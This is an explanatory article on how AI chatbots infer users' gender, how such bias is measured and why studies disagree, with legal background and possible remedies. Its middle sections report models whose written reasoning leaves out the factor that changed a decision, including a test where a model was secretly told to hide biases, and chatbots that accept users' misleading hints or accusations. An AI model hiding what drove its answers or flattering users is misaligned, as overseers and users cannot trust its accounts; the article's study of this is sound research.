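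An employer who rejects a woman because software recognised her name as a woman's has treated her differently because of her sex, even if her application never mentioned it. The law is less clear about a man whom the software mistakes for a woman. Title VII doesn't mention perceived sex, and some lower courts have rejected claims based on mistaken perceptions of other traits. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has issued guidance on national origin that covers people who are wrongly thought to have a certain ethnic background, and the same reasoning would protect the man.

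European Union law focuses on why someone was treated less favourably. Directive 2006/54 prohibits less favourable treatment "on grounds of sex" in recruitment and pay, and its text does not require the employer to be right about the person's sex. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar rule on ethnic origin could protect a shopkeeper who was not Roma but suffered from a measure directed at a mostly Roma district. The same reasoning would probably cover a mistaken inference about sex, though the case did not decide that.

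Directive 2004/113 extends the EU's ban on sex discrimination to services, including healthcare. Its preamble says that differences in care are not discrimination if they result from physical differences between women and men. Advice that depends on a patient's sex can therefore be lawful, but a model that infers sex from a name or writing style may get it wrong and give the patient unsuitable advice.

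## Why are these inferences hard to detect, and why do tests disagree?

If a model advises a woman to ask for less pay than it would tell a man to ask for, she will probably never find out, because she sees only her own answer, which may be sensible on its own. Researchers can compare thousands of answers, but their results often conflict, partly because they signal gender to the model in different ways.

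### What one user can see

Suppose a chatbot tells Emily to ask for $88,000 and Oliver to ask for $90,000 for the same job. Both figures are reasonable, so neither user has reason to complain. Even if they compared notes, they couldn't tell whether the difference came from their names, something else in their messages or chance, since the same question can produce different figures on different days. The harm exists only in the pattern across many answers. If the chatbot usually suggests $2,000 less to women, those who follow its advice may earn less, even though each answer is reasonable on its own.

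A wrong pronoun is easier to notice because the user knows the right one. Users have no such check on a salary figure, a list of careers or the tone of a cover letter.

The company that runs a chatbot can look for patterns across its users, as OpenAI did when it replayed private chats under different names. Outside researchers can't see those chats, so they have to write their own prompts or use conversations that people have agreed to share. Both may differ from what most users type.

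### How many answers it takes

A chatbot might wrongly dismiss a worrying symptom for 5% of men and 6% of women. If a million men and a million women asked about the symptom, 10,000 more women than men would get bad advice. But a test with only 100 answers for each group would produce, on average, five bad answers for men and six for women. In more than four out of ten such tests, chance alone would make the women's total equal to the men's or lower.

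A standard formula gives the number of answers a reliable comparison needs. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time. The first requirement gives the number 1.96 in the formula, and the second gives 0.84:

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

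A user who asked 100 times a day under each name would need nearly three months. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small differences take many more answers to detect. Telling 5% from 15% takes about 140 answers per group, while telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 31,000.

Researchers need fewer cases if they give the model each case twice and change only the cue. In an invented example, a model judges 2,500 job applications, each in a woman's and a man's version, and accepts about half. It makes the same decision on both versions of 2,350 applications. It accepts only the woman's version of 110 and only the man's version of 40, so the gap is 70 in 2,500, or 2.8 percentage points. If gender made no difference, the 150 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 110 to 40 would almost never happen by chance. With 2,500 women and 2,500 different men, the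 same gap would be barely statistically significant, because the applicants would differ in many other ways.

### Why a model can pass a direct test

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with tests that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed. On questions that invite a stereotyped guess, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

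The researchers then tried a less direct task, adapted from a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. They gave the model a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. In another version, the words were school subjects and the choice was between "girl" and "boy". GPT-4 paired seven subjects with "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven with "boy", five of them in science or mathematics. The score adds these two shares and subtracts 1:

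5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They scored the models' pairings from −1, where every pairing reverses the stereotype, to 1, where every pairing fits it. A score of 0 means no pattern. All eight models linked science with boys.

In a third task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then had to choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben management. Much of the bias disappeared when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. A model can approve everyone when it judges people separately, but even a slight preference decides the outcome when only one person can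 have the role.

The word scores also predicted the decisions. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list may have influenced the decision that followed. For example, writing "management – Ben" may have made it more likely to give Ben the workshop.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a statistics blog post about an earlier version of the study, Jessica (2024) argues that the results are unsurprising. Post-training changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompt it covers, so a tester can usually find another kind that brings back an old association. Testers also have no agreed rules for choosing prompts, which makes a large effect easy to produce. Jessica suggests giving more weight to tasks that people often use models for, such as ranking résumés.

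Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to divide household words between Julia and Ben, which is a good reason not to treat the word scores as a measure of harm. But the study does show that a model can pass direct tests and still favour a stereotype elsewhere, and one clear example is enough to establish that. *Reading Between the Prompts* found a similar gap between models' answers about a user's gender and what their activations contained. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same word task and found that models which showed no bias when asked directly mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

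Bai and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task on newer ones, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Averaged over 15 stereotypes, reasoning cut the score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't, though the two models may differ in other ways. Reasoning barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. The link between gender and career was among those that weakened most.

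Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation "cause" gets from phrases like "cause damage", so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Reasoning may instead make a model more likely to treat the task as a test of stereotypes. Whatever the reason, a tester who turns reasoning on may find much less bias than a user would see in quick answers from the same model.

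### What the written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can omit a factor that changed its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning didn't cite religion in either case. It treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

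The researchers automated the search for such cases. One model suggested factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in each factor. The tested model then judged both versions, and another model checked its reasoning. The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the tested model cited it in its reasoning in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

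The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using 766 to 2,500 pairs for each factor. They found 22 unmentioned effects of gender, all favouring women, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The number of separate biases is smaller, because the researchers tested gender in several ways, such as swapping pronouns or changing "Neil" to "Neila", and one model could show the same preference in more than one test.

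To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors without mentioning them. The method detected 85% of these hidden biases. But some of the effects it labels as gender may not come from gender alone, because the rewriting can change other things too. The hiring test covered only software engineering, so it can't show whether the models would favour women applying for nursing jobs.

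xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race unusually often, in 67.5% of its ordinary answers compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. This makes its decisions easier to check but doesn't make them fairer, because a factor can influence a model's decision even when the model mentions it. In some loan decisions, Grok's answer mentioned the applicant's background and called it irrelevant, but the only way to test that claim is to compare decisions.

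A model's written reasoning is output from the same system that produces its answer. It may leave out some of what affected the answer, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

### Why a confession proves little

A user who suspects bias may ask the chatbot, "Did you say that because I'm a woman?" The reply is poor evidence, whether it is yes or no. The chatbot has no record of what it would have told a man, and its explanation, like its reasoning, can omit the real cause.

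Chatbots also tend to go along with what users suggest. *StabilityBench* added misleading hints, including false statements and signs of what the user believed, to questions on mathematics, health and safety. Models often gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without the hint. An accusation of sexism also hints at the expected answer, so an apology may show only that the chatbot has accepted the accusation.

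Asking models to check their own answers has produced opposite results. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own stereotyped answers, it mostly found nothing wrong. *Could you be wrong* (2025) asked ChatGPT the question in its title after a similar word task, and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias. The wording of the question or the version of the model may explain the difference. A word list is also an easy case, because the whole pattern is visible in one answer. If a chatbot suggests a slightly low salary, neither the chatbot nor the user can detect the pattern from that answer alone.

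### Different cues for the same gender

Researchers who compare many answers avoid these problems, but they still have to choose how to tell the model, or hint, that someone is a woman or a man. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much that choice matters.

They took 501 of Kearney and colleagues' questions about medical care, salaries and legal rights, whose right answers don't depend on who is asking. They expanded these into 14,440 questions and combined them with various cues to make 14.8 million prompts. GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B had to answer each with "yes", "no" or a sum of money. The study covered race as well as gender, and it used three kinds of cue for gender:

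- **A name.** A short note, like one from a chatbot's memory feature, gave the user's first name. The names came from three lists of 200.
- **An earlier conversation.** The question followed a real chat between a woman or a man and a language model, from one of two public collections.
- **A stated identity.** A note described the user directly, for example as "a female" or "a Black male".

For each cue, the researchers divided the women's result by the men's. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. A ratio of 0.98 means that the model told women to ask for salaries 2% lower than men's or, for the other questions, answered "yes" to women 2% less often. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios that different versions of the cues produced.

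| Advice | Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Direction reversed? | Cues that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-5.2 | 0.985 | 1.001 | Yes | 1 of 7 |
| Medical | Llama | 0.977 | 1.007 | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Medical | OLMo | 0.994 | 1.007 | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.989 | 1.019 | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| Legal | Llama | 0.990 | 1.032 | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | OLMo | 1.003 | 1.046 | No | 0 of 7 |
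| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.007 | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | Llama | 0.976 | 1.007 | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | OLMo | 0.976 | 1.004 | Yes | 2 of 7 |

The gender gap changed direction depending on the cue in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject. If Llama's suggested salary request for men were $90,000, its suggestion for women would be about $2,200 lower with one cue and about $600 higher with another. Two researchers could each test Llama carefully with one of these cues and publish opposite conclusions.

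The last column shows how often a study with only one cue would reach a different result from the majority. The researchers classed each cue's result as favouring women, favouring men or showing no difference, and compared it with the majority result for that model and subject. Fourteen of the 62 results (22.6%) disagreed.

The gaps are small, with ratios from 0.976 to 1.046 across all the cues, and some of the reversals are weaker than the word suggests. The researchers counted a reversal when the ratios for two cues fell on opposite sides of 1 and their margins of error did not overlap, even if one of the two was indistinguishable from 1. GPT-5.2's salary advice counts as reversed with ratios between 0.999 and 1.007. In a case like that, one cue may show a slight advantage for women and another no difference.

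The name cues never disagreed with the majority on gender. This is weak evidence for trusting names most, because three of the seven cues were lists of names and so supplied much of the majority they were compared with. The study is also limited as a test of gender because its names and conversations came only from groups of Black and White Americans, it included no non-binary people, and the models could not explain or qualify their answers.

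### Why the cues have different effects

A cue can fail because the model doesn't connect it with the group. Tonneau and colleagues checked this for race by asking the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from a note that included their race, between 9% and 36% from their names, depending on the list of names, and fewer than 1% from their earlier conversations. The researchers did not repeat this check for gender. Models can usually infer gender from common Western names much more easily than race, but it may be just as hard to infer from a conversation about credit cards.

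Cues also add other information to a prompt. A name adds a few words, whereas an earlier conversation added roughly 140 to 250. The conversations were also more positive and polite than the bare questions. Their length, tone and topics could each affect the answers.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They tested six cues, four of which were a name or a stated identity, placed either in the chatbot's hidden instructions or in the user's message. The other two were conversation histories, written either by a person or by a language model. The tasks included giving medical and legal advice, spotting false medical claims, judging quarrels from Reddit and writing about politics.

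Gemma 3 27B's answer to one medical question varied with the type of gender cue. It advised seeking care when it had no cue and after every conversation history. When users stated their gender in their message, it answered "no" to the woman, the man and the non-binary person. When they gave a name instead, it answered "yes" only to the man.

The researchers made 24 comparisons for each cue, covering gender, race and age in eight sets of questions. Groups got significantly different results in one comparison when a name appeared in the hidden instructions, in nine when the cue was a conversation with a real person, and in 20 when users stated their identity. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may treat such a statement as a request for a tailored answer. People rarely state their gender before asking about a salary, so tests that rely on such statements may exaggerate the differences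 between groups in ordinary use.

The result for real conversations also warrants caution, because the researchers used only five conversations per group. A single conversation on an unusual topic would affect a fifth of that group's answers, so collecting thousands of answers doesn't make up for having so few conversations.

Non-binary users got different results from women, men or both in six of the eight sets of questions, most often when they stated their gender. In some comparisons, they got advice to seek medical care, and answers that they qualified for government benefits, more often than other users did. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite for benefits in two models and for medical care in one. The studies used different models as well as different cues, so the cue is only one possible reason for the conflict.

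Weeber and colleagues also found that results under different cues were strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. Most of the correlation comes from the questions, since a model will tell almost anyone with chest pain to see a doctor, whatever the cue. The small gap between women and men can still change direction from one cue to another, so tests that use different cues can reach conflicting conclusions about bias.

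### Tests that measure their own wording

The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the cue. Gao and Kreiss found that models use "he" less when the prompt mentions gender, so a model may show less of a male default in a test that asks openly about gender than in an ordinary story. They also found that phrasing the prompt as an instruction, as tests often do, changes the pronouns, though usually by less.

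In repeats of two published tests of gender bias, small changes that made gender more prominent shifted the measured bias significantly and in some cases reversed its direction. The original results may have been accurate for the tests' exact wording, but they don't describe a fixed property of the models.

How researchers score the answers can enlarge such shifts. If a change of wording lowers the probability of "he" from 52% to 48% and raises that of "they" from 48% to 52%, a score based on probabilities moves by four percentage points, while a score that records only the more likely pronoun moves from all "he" to all "they". Gao and Kreiss found that counting the models' choices generally produced larger shifts than comparing probabilities.

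Text that openly discusses gender may contain "they" more often, and a model trained on it would reproduce the pattern. Gao and Kreiss therefore see no need to assume that models behave differently because they detect a test. Both explanations pose the same practical problem for measuring bias. The researchers recommend varying the prompts, reporting how much the result changes between them, and making tests look less like tests.

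### Why names matter in some studies and not in others

In the résumé studies, the name belonged to the person the model was judging, while in the advice studies it belonged to a user asking about something else, such as a symptom or a legal dispute. A name is more likely to affect a decision about the person who has it than an answer to a question where the name is irrelevant. Where the name appears also seems to matter, since names in the hidden instructions had the least effect of any cue that Weeber and colleagues tested.

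Test results also depend on the type of answer. OpenAI's study showed that a story leaves much more room for a stereotype than a "yes" or "no". The choice of measure can affect the results too. Van Koevering and Field found no significant effect of names, but they looked at length and readability, not at what a letter praised.

Sample size explains some of the remaining conflict. With about 361,000 résumés, An and colleagues could find a difference far too small for a study with 30 pairs of letters to detect, so the two studies might disagree even if the models treated names identically.

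The choice of names may matter less than expected. Tonneau and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without a name and found that their three lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99), although the lists shared few names. But the effects of names associated with Black people and names associated with White people were also correlated at about 0.99, and the paper reports similar patterns for gender. Most of the change therefore came from adding a note with a name in it, regardless of whose name it was. Researchers who compared a woman's name with no name could easily mistake the effect of the note for an effect of gender.

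A finding that names have no effect is therefore informative only about similar tasks, and only if the model associates the names with a gender.

### Is it gender or only wording?

Many reported gender effects may be responses to wording rather than to gender. Models react to length, politeness, topic and reading level, and a study that changes these along with gender can't separate their effects. The clearest example concerns race, where dialect changed a model's advice without any sign that the model had inferred the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues rewrote questions in African American English, and OLMo recommended salaries about 8% lower than for the standard version. When asked to guess the race of the people who had written these questions, OLMo never answered "Black".

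This example is strong but not conclusive, because a model's direct answer about a user can differ from the information in its activations. Other results from the same study suggest that inference sometimes affects a model's answers. The race a model inferred still predicted its answers in seven of nine combinations of model and subject after the researchers accounted for the question, the prompt's reading level and the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,200 more to users it inferred to be Black than to those it inferred to be White. The researchers did not run this analysis for gender, so the relative effects of inference and wording may be different there.

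The usual reply to the sceptic is that people who write a certain way are affected whether or not the model infers anything about them. Tonneau and colleagues point out that whether this creates a gap between groups depends on how often each group writes that way in real life.

The reply is right, but the gap between women and men may be much smaller than the effect of the wording. Suppose that 10% of hedged requests get a poor answer, compared with 6% of direct ones, and that women hedge in 30% of their requests and men in 20%. The rates of poor answers are then:

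women: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 6% = 7.2%

men: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 6% = 6.8%

The wording makes a difference of 4 percentage points, but the gap between women and men is only 0.4 points. An experiment that compares a heavily hedged request with a blunt one measures the effect of wording, so reporting its result as the difference in how a chatbot treats women and men would be a mistake.

The cause still matters to the individual user. If a model responds differently to a woman because she hedges, writing bluntly protects her, but it may not help if the model infers her gender from her name or her topic.

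## What can be done, and should a model ever guess?

Developers can try to stop a model from inferring gender, allow it to do so only when the task depends on gender, or let it freely tailor its answers to the gender it infers. Several technical remedies also exist, but few have had much testing with real users.

### Three positions

The case for never inferring gender rests on self-determination. If people are the authorities on their own gender, a model shouldn't infer it from a name or a hobby, even when the inference would be right. Wrong inferences also fall most heavily on people whom others already misgender. And under a flat ban, developers don't have to judge which stereotypes are accurate enough to use. Neplenbroek and colleagues come close to this position. They accept that personalization can help users, but think a model should ideally stay neutral about anyone who hasn't stated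 their gender, even if that person's interests fit a stereotype.

A more permissive position allows inference where the answer depends on gender, as long as the model says what it has assumed. Some tasks force a choice, and users can correct an assumption they can see. Jin and colleagues allow for this position, since they count it as a failure not only when a model personalizes where that is unethical, but also when it gives everyone the same answer where personalizing would be right.

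Others would let a model personalize freely because users benefit. Good teachers and shop assistants adapt to people without announcing it, and most people would find the announcement odd. A guess that is right for most users saves them the time that questions and disclaimers take. All seven models that Jin and colleagues tested gave different answers to prompts in American and British English, which is presumably what many users would want.

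But adapting answers to users can leave them worse informed. In another of their tests, the user stated a true or false belief and then asked a factual question about something else. GPT-4 was right 88.7% of the time after a true statement and about 7 percentage points less often after a false one. These users had stated their beliefs, so the model didn't have to infer them.

### Four cases

"I am tired" in Spanish is *estoy cansado* for a man and *estoy cansada* for a woman. A model that never infers gender can give both translations and label them, which is probably the most useful answer. Giving every version is impractical for longer texts. A report that mentions ten people of unstated gender has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of "he" and "she", so the model has to choose. A short list of its choices would let the user correct them. A model that personalizes freely would leave out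 the list, and users who can't read Spanish couldn't notice the mistakes.

Sex can matter a great deal in a medical question. Sudden, severe pain low in the abdomen may come from a pregnancy outside the womb or from a twisted testicle, and both are emergencies. A chatbot that inferred from the name Emily that the user was female, and mentioned only pregnancy, could miss a twisted testicle in a transgender woman. One that inferred from the name Oliver that the user was male could miss a pregnancy in a transgender man. The right answer depends on the user's body, and a name is an unreliable guide to that. The chatbot can cover both possibilities, tell the user to get help at once and then ask about their body. Jin and colleagues describe the same kind of answer to their football question, giving the colour of each ball.

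A model writing a cover letter in English has no good reason to infer the applicant's gender. The letter is in the first person, so it needs no "he" or "she", and gender doesn't change the applicant's qualifications. Even a correct inference could do harm, for example by making a woman's letter warmer and less about her results. An applicant who wants a warm letter can ask for one. A letter in Spanish or Polish does need gendered endings, but the model has no reason to use gender for anything else.

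Letting a model personalize freely by gender is easiest to defend in stories. A character has no gender until the author picks one, and a parent who wanted a hero instead of a heroine can easily say so. Still, the stories suffer little if the model ignores the user's gender, since it can vary the characters anyway. Leaving out the characters' gender altogether is a worse solution, because the models that often did this in the animal stories wrote almost no female characters.

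Inferring gender only where it matters works best in all four cases, but it requires the model to disclose the inference, which is hard. A model can point out a word ending it chose, but it can't reliably report an inference that only changed its tone, because its explanations often omit what affected the answer.

### What makes a guess harmful

The cover letter and the translation differ in whether gender is relevant to the task. One check is whether a well-informed user would want the answer to depend on gender. If not, guessing correctly doesn't justify using the guess, since a model that identified every woman correctly could still advise all of them to ask for less pay.

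The stakes matter as well. Suppose a model's guess has a 5% chance of being wrong and a question would take the user 5 seconds to answer. A wrong guess in a bedtime story might take 20 seconds to fix, whereas a wrong ending in a letter to a Spanish employer might cause an hour of trouble. The average cost of guessing is then:

story: 0.05 × 20 seconds = 1 second

letter: 0.05 × 3,600 seconds = 180 seconds

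So the model should guess in the story and ask about the letter. This assumes the 5% is accurate, but models' confidence about gender is often poorly calibrated.

The errors also fall mostly on the same people, which an average doesn't show. If a model relies on names and gets 95% of users right, it will get largely the same 5% wrong every time, and they will have to correct it in each new chat while most users never do. It will be wrong about a non-binary person whenever it chooses between "woman" and "man". Guessing can therefore save time overall and still be unfair to the people the model keeps getting wrong.

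People can correct a guess only if they can see it. A user can spot a wrong pronoun in a story about themselves. In the earlier example, Emily can't correct the reference letter that Lakisha asked a chatbot to write, because Emily never sees the conversation. The case for caution is strongest when a guess is irrelevant to the task, affects something important and stays hidden from the person it concerns. Guesses made in hiring and pay decisions often meet all three conditions.

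### Asking and neutral wording

The simplest remedy is to ask the user, and a narrow question is usually enough. For a translation, the question can be which word ending to use, and for advice about a pain, it might be whether the user could be pregnant. Asking for the user's gender could cause problems of its own, because the reply stays in the conversation and may affect later answers about something else. Weeber and colleagues found far more differences between groups when users stated their identity than when a name appeared in the hidden instructions.

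A model can avoid guessing someone's gender by using neutral wording, such as writing "they", repeating the person's name or opening a letter with "Hello". This suits summaries and customer service. But a description without gendered words can still signal a gender, and "they" is a mistake for a woman who has asked for "she".

### Removing names before a decision

An employer can delete names, titles and pronouns from applications before giving them to a model, then restore these details afterwards to contact the candidates. This is reliable, but only for the details removed, because a model can't react to a name it never receives. Applicants don't have to do anything.

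The effect of removing names and pronouns depends on what else in the text influences the decision. In Keita and colleagues' salary test, descriptions such as "technical lead" affected the estimates more consistently than names, titles and pronouns did. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field conclude that fixes aimed at names and pronouns will miss bias that comes from wording. That is right for the drafting tasks they studied, but removing names is still worthwhile in résumé screening, where they have changed decisions.

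### Rewriting the request

A tool could remove hedges and other cues to gender from each request before the model answers it. Jin and colleagues suggest converting prompts to a default style where personalization would be unethical. Rewriting requests would probably change the replies, since GPT-4 responded differently to the two versions of each request in Van Koevering and Field's experiment.

But every rewrite uses extra tokens, which users have to spend if they do it themselves. Van Koevering and Field object that this puts "a price on women-associated linguistic features." The price of rewriting one email would be tiny. The choice of default is a more serious problem, because the men-associated style drew the more formal replies. Van Koevering and Field warn that people could feel pressure to give up their usual way of writing, or could use chatbots less at work. Rewriting can also change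 what someone is asking for, as happened when GPT-4 rewrote the student's request about a homework grade.

The company that runs the chatbot could rewrite requests itself, warn users about their wording or adjust the replies afterwards. Van Koevering and Field think these measures risk being paternalistic, since some users may prefer the plainer letter. They would rather train models to write for the document's reader than to follow the style of the request. A letter to an employer would then be equally formal whether the user had written "maybe we could" or "write". Their experiment did not test this, but GPT-4's politeness already stayed steady when the politeness of the requests varied widely. Reinforcement learning also reduced the name biases in OpenAI's study, so training can change how a model responds to such cues.

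### Steering the model

Steering changes the model's activations while it runs. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a method that multiplies the weights of a trained probe by a chosen factor and adds the result to the activations at some of the model's layers. In the earlier example of a model with two activations, 1.5 and 1, the probe gave an 88% probability that the user was a woman. Suppose that the user has said he is a man. A probe for "man" would have the opposite weights, −2 and 1, and adding them once gives:

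(1.5, 1) + 1 × (−2, 1) = (−0.5, 2)

The score for "woman" is now 2 × (−0.5) − 1 × 2 = −3, which is a probability of about 5%.

The researchers applied this to conversations in which users had stated their gender or another trait and then raised topics stereotypically linked with a different group. When they steered the models towards the stated group, that group had the lowest surprisal by the end of the conversation more than 77% of the time in every model, and 100% of the time for many groups. The models also mentioned the group more often in their answers, which is not always an improvement, since a woman who asks for a book may not want one about being a woman. When the researchers increased the factor far enough, the answers contained only the name of the group.

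Steering did not work as intended when users had not stated a trait. The researchers pushed the models towards the probe's "no information" category, hoping to cancel what the stereotyped topics had suggested. Surprisal improved for some traits, but the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before when answering indirect questions. This may be because the probe had learned the category from bland greetings such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." Making the activations more like those for a greeting may not remove what six messages about clothing design added. This failure matters more in practice than the success because many users never state their gender.

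Van Koevering and Field ran into a different problem when they steered a small Llama model along the direction their probe had found for wording. Pushing towards women-associated language produced more hedges, which shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. They conclude that the model's representation of this style is entangled with features it needs for coherent writing. Jin and colleagues hope that research on models' internals will eventually make the models "blind" to cues about the user, but neither experiment came close to that. Both used small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

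### Letting users see and change the guess

Another approach is to show users what the model appears to have inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype called TalkTuner. Its dashboard, beside the chat, displays the user traits that probes detect. The user can pin a trait to a chosen value, and the software steers the model to match.

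The display changes as the user types. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult", and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to "older adult".

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates were right 78% of the time. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but with so few participants, one or two people could account for much of that gap. Participants valued seeing the estimates and felt more in control, but some were uncomfortable with what the chatbot had inferred. One man wanted its answers to fit his true gender, which suggests some users would welcome personalization if they could correct it.

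Chen and colleagues also describe a user getting better answers after pinning the gender to "male". The dashboard can expose a bias that a single user normally couldn't notice. It is less satisfactory as a remedy, because a woman shouldn't have to tell a chatbot that she is a man to get a fuller answer.

The dashboard has other limits. It shows what a probe detects, which may not be what the model uses, and the only genders it covered were female and male. It also doesn't help people like Emily, whom someone else is writing about. But it comes closer than the other remedies to letting users know when a model infers their identity and control whether and how this affects the answers, as Neplenbroek and colleagues ask.

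### What OpenAI tells its models

Under OpenAI's rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (version dated 27 October 2025), a model that helps with a decision should not show a preference based on demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. In one example, a user asks for a mark out of 5 for a proof of Pythagoras' theorem by a student called Mike, and then for the same proof by Maria. Giving Mike 5 and Maria 4.5 would break the rule.

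This is a "root" rule, which neither users nor businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Personalization in OpenAI's own consumer products can't override it either. So OpenAI limits how freely its models can personalize their help with decisions.

The fairness rule limits how a model uses gender but doesn't stop the model from inferring it. A model could assume Maria is a girl and still comply, as long as the assumption didn't change her mark. OpenAI also wants models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. That advice isn't about gender in particular, but it would suit the translation case. The document also gives "Yes" as the right answer to whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. The US executive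 order on "woke AI" criticized the opposite answer.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

### The European ruling on "Mr" and "Ms"

Under European data protection law, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse then went to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which put questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

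The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in January 2025, in case C-394/23, that personalizing messages by a customer's presumed gender is not objectively indispensable to a contract for rail travel. The court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), points out that the rail company could address everyone in generic, inclusive terms instead. A company can also justify using data by a "legitimate interest", such as marketing, but only if it told customers about that interest, uses the data only as far as strictly necessary, and customers' rights do not outweigh the interest. Those rights may outweigh it when using the data could lead to discrimination based on gender identity.

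The French court applied the ruling on 31 July 2025, as ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets* reports. The company may let customers give a title but can't require one, according to the Conseil d'État's summary, *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*. Gender matters for some services, such as sleeping compartments reserved for women travelling alone, but that doesn't justify asking every passenger. This reasoning is close to the position that a model should infer gender only where it matters.

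The case concerned a form that customers filled in, not software that guesses, but a company whose chatbot inferred gender only to personalize its greetings would also struggle to show that it needed to, because a generic greeting would do. It might also find it harder than the railway to show that it had informed customers, since people who tick "Madame" at least know what they have disclosed. The Conseil d'État also notes, citing the European ruling, that customers' right to object afterwards has no bearing on whether the data were necessary. By the same reasoning, letting customers correct a chatbot's guess would not show that the chatbot needed to guess.
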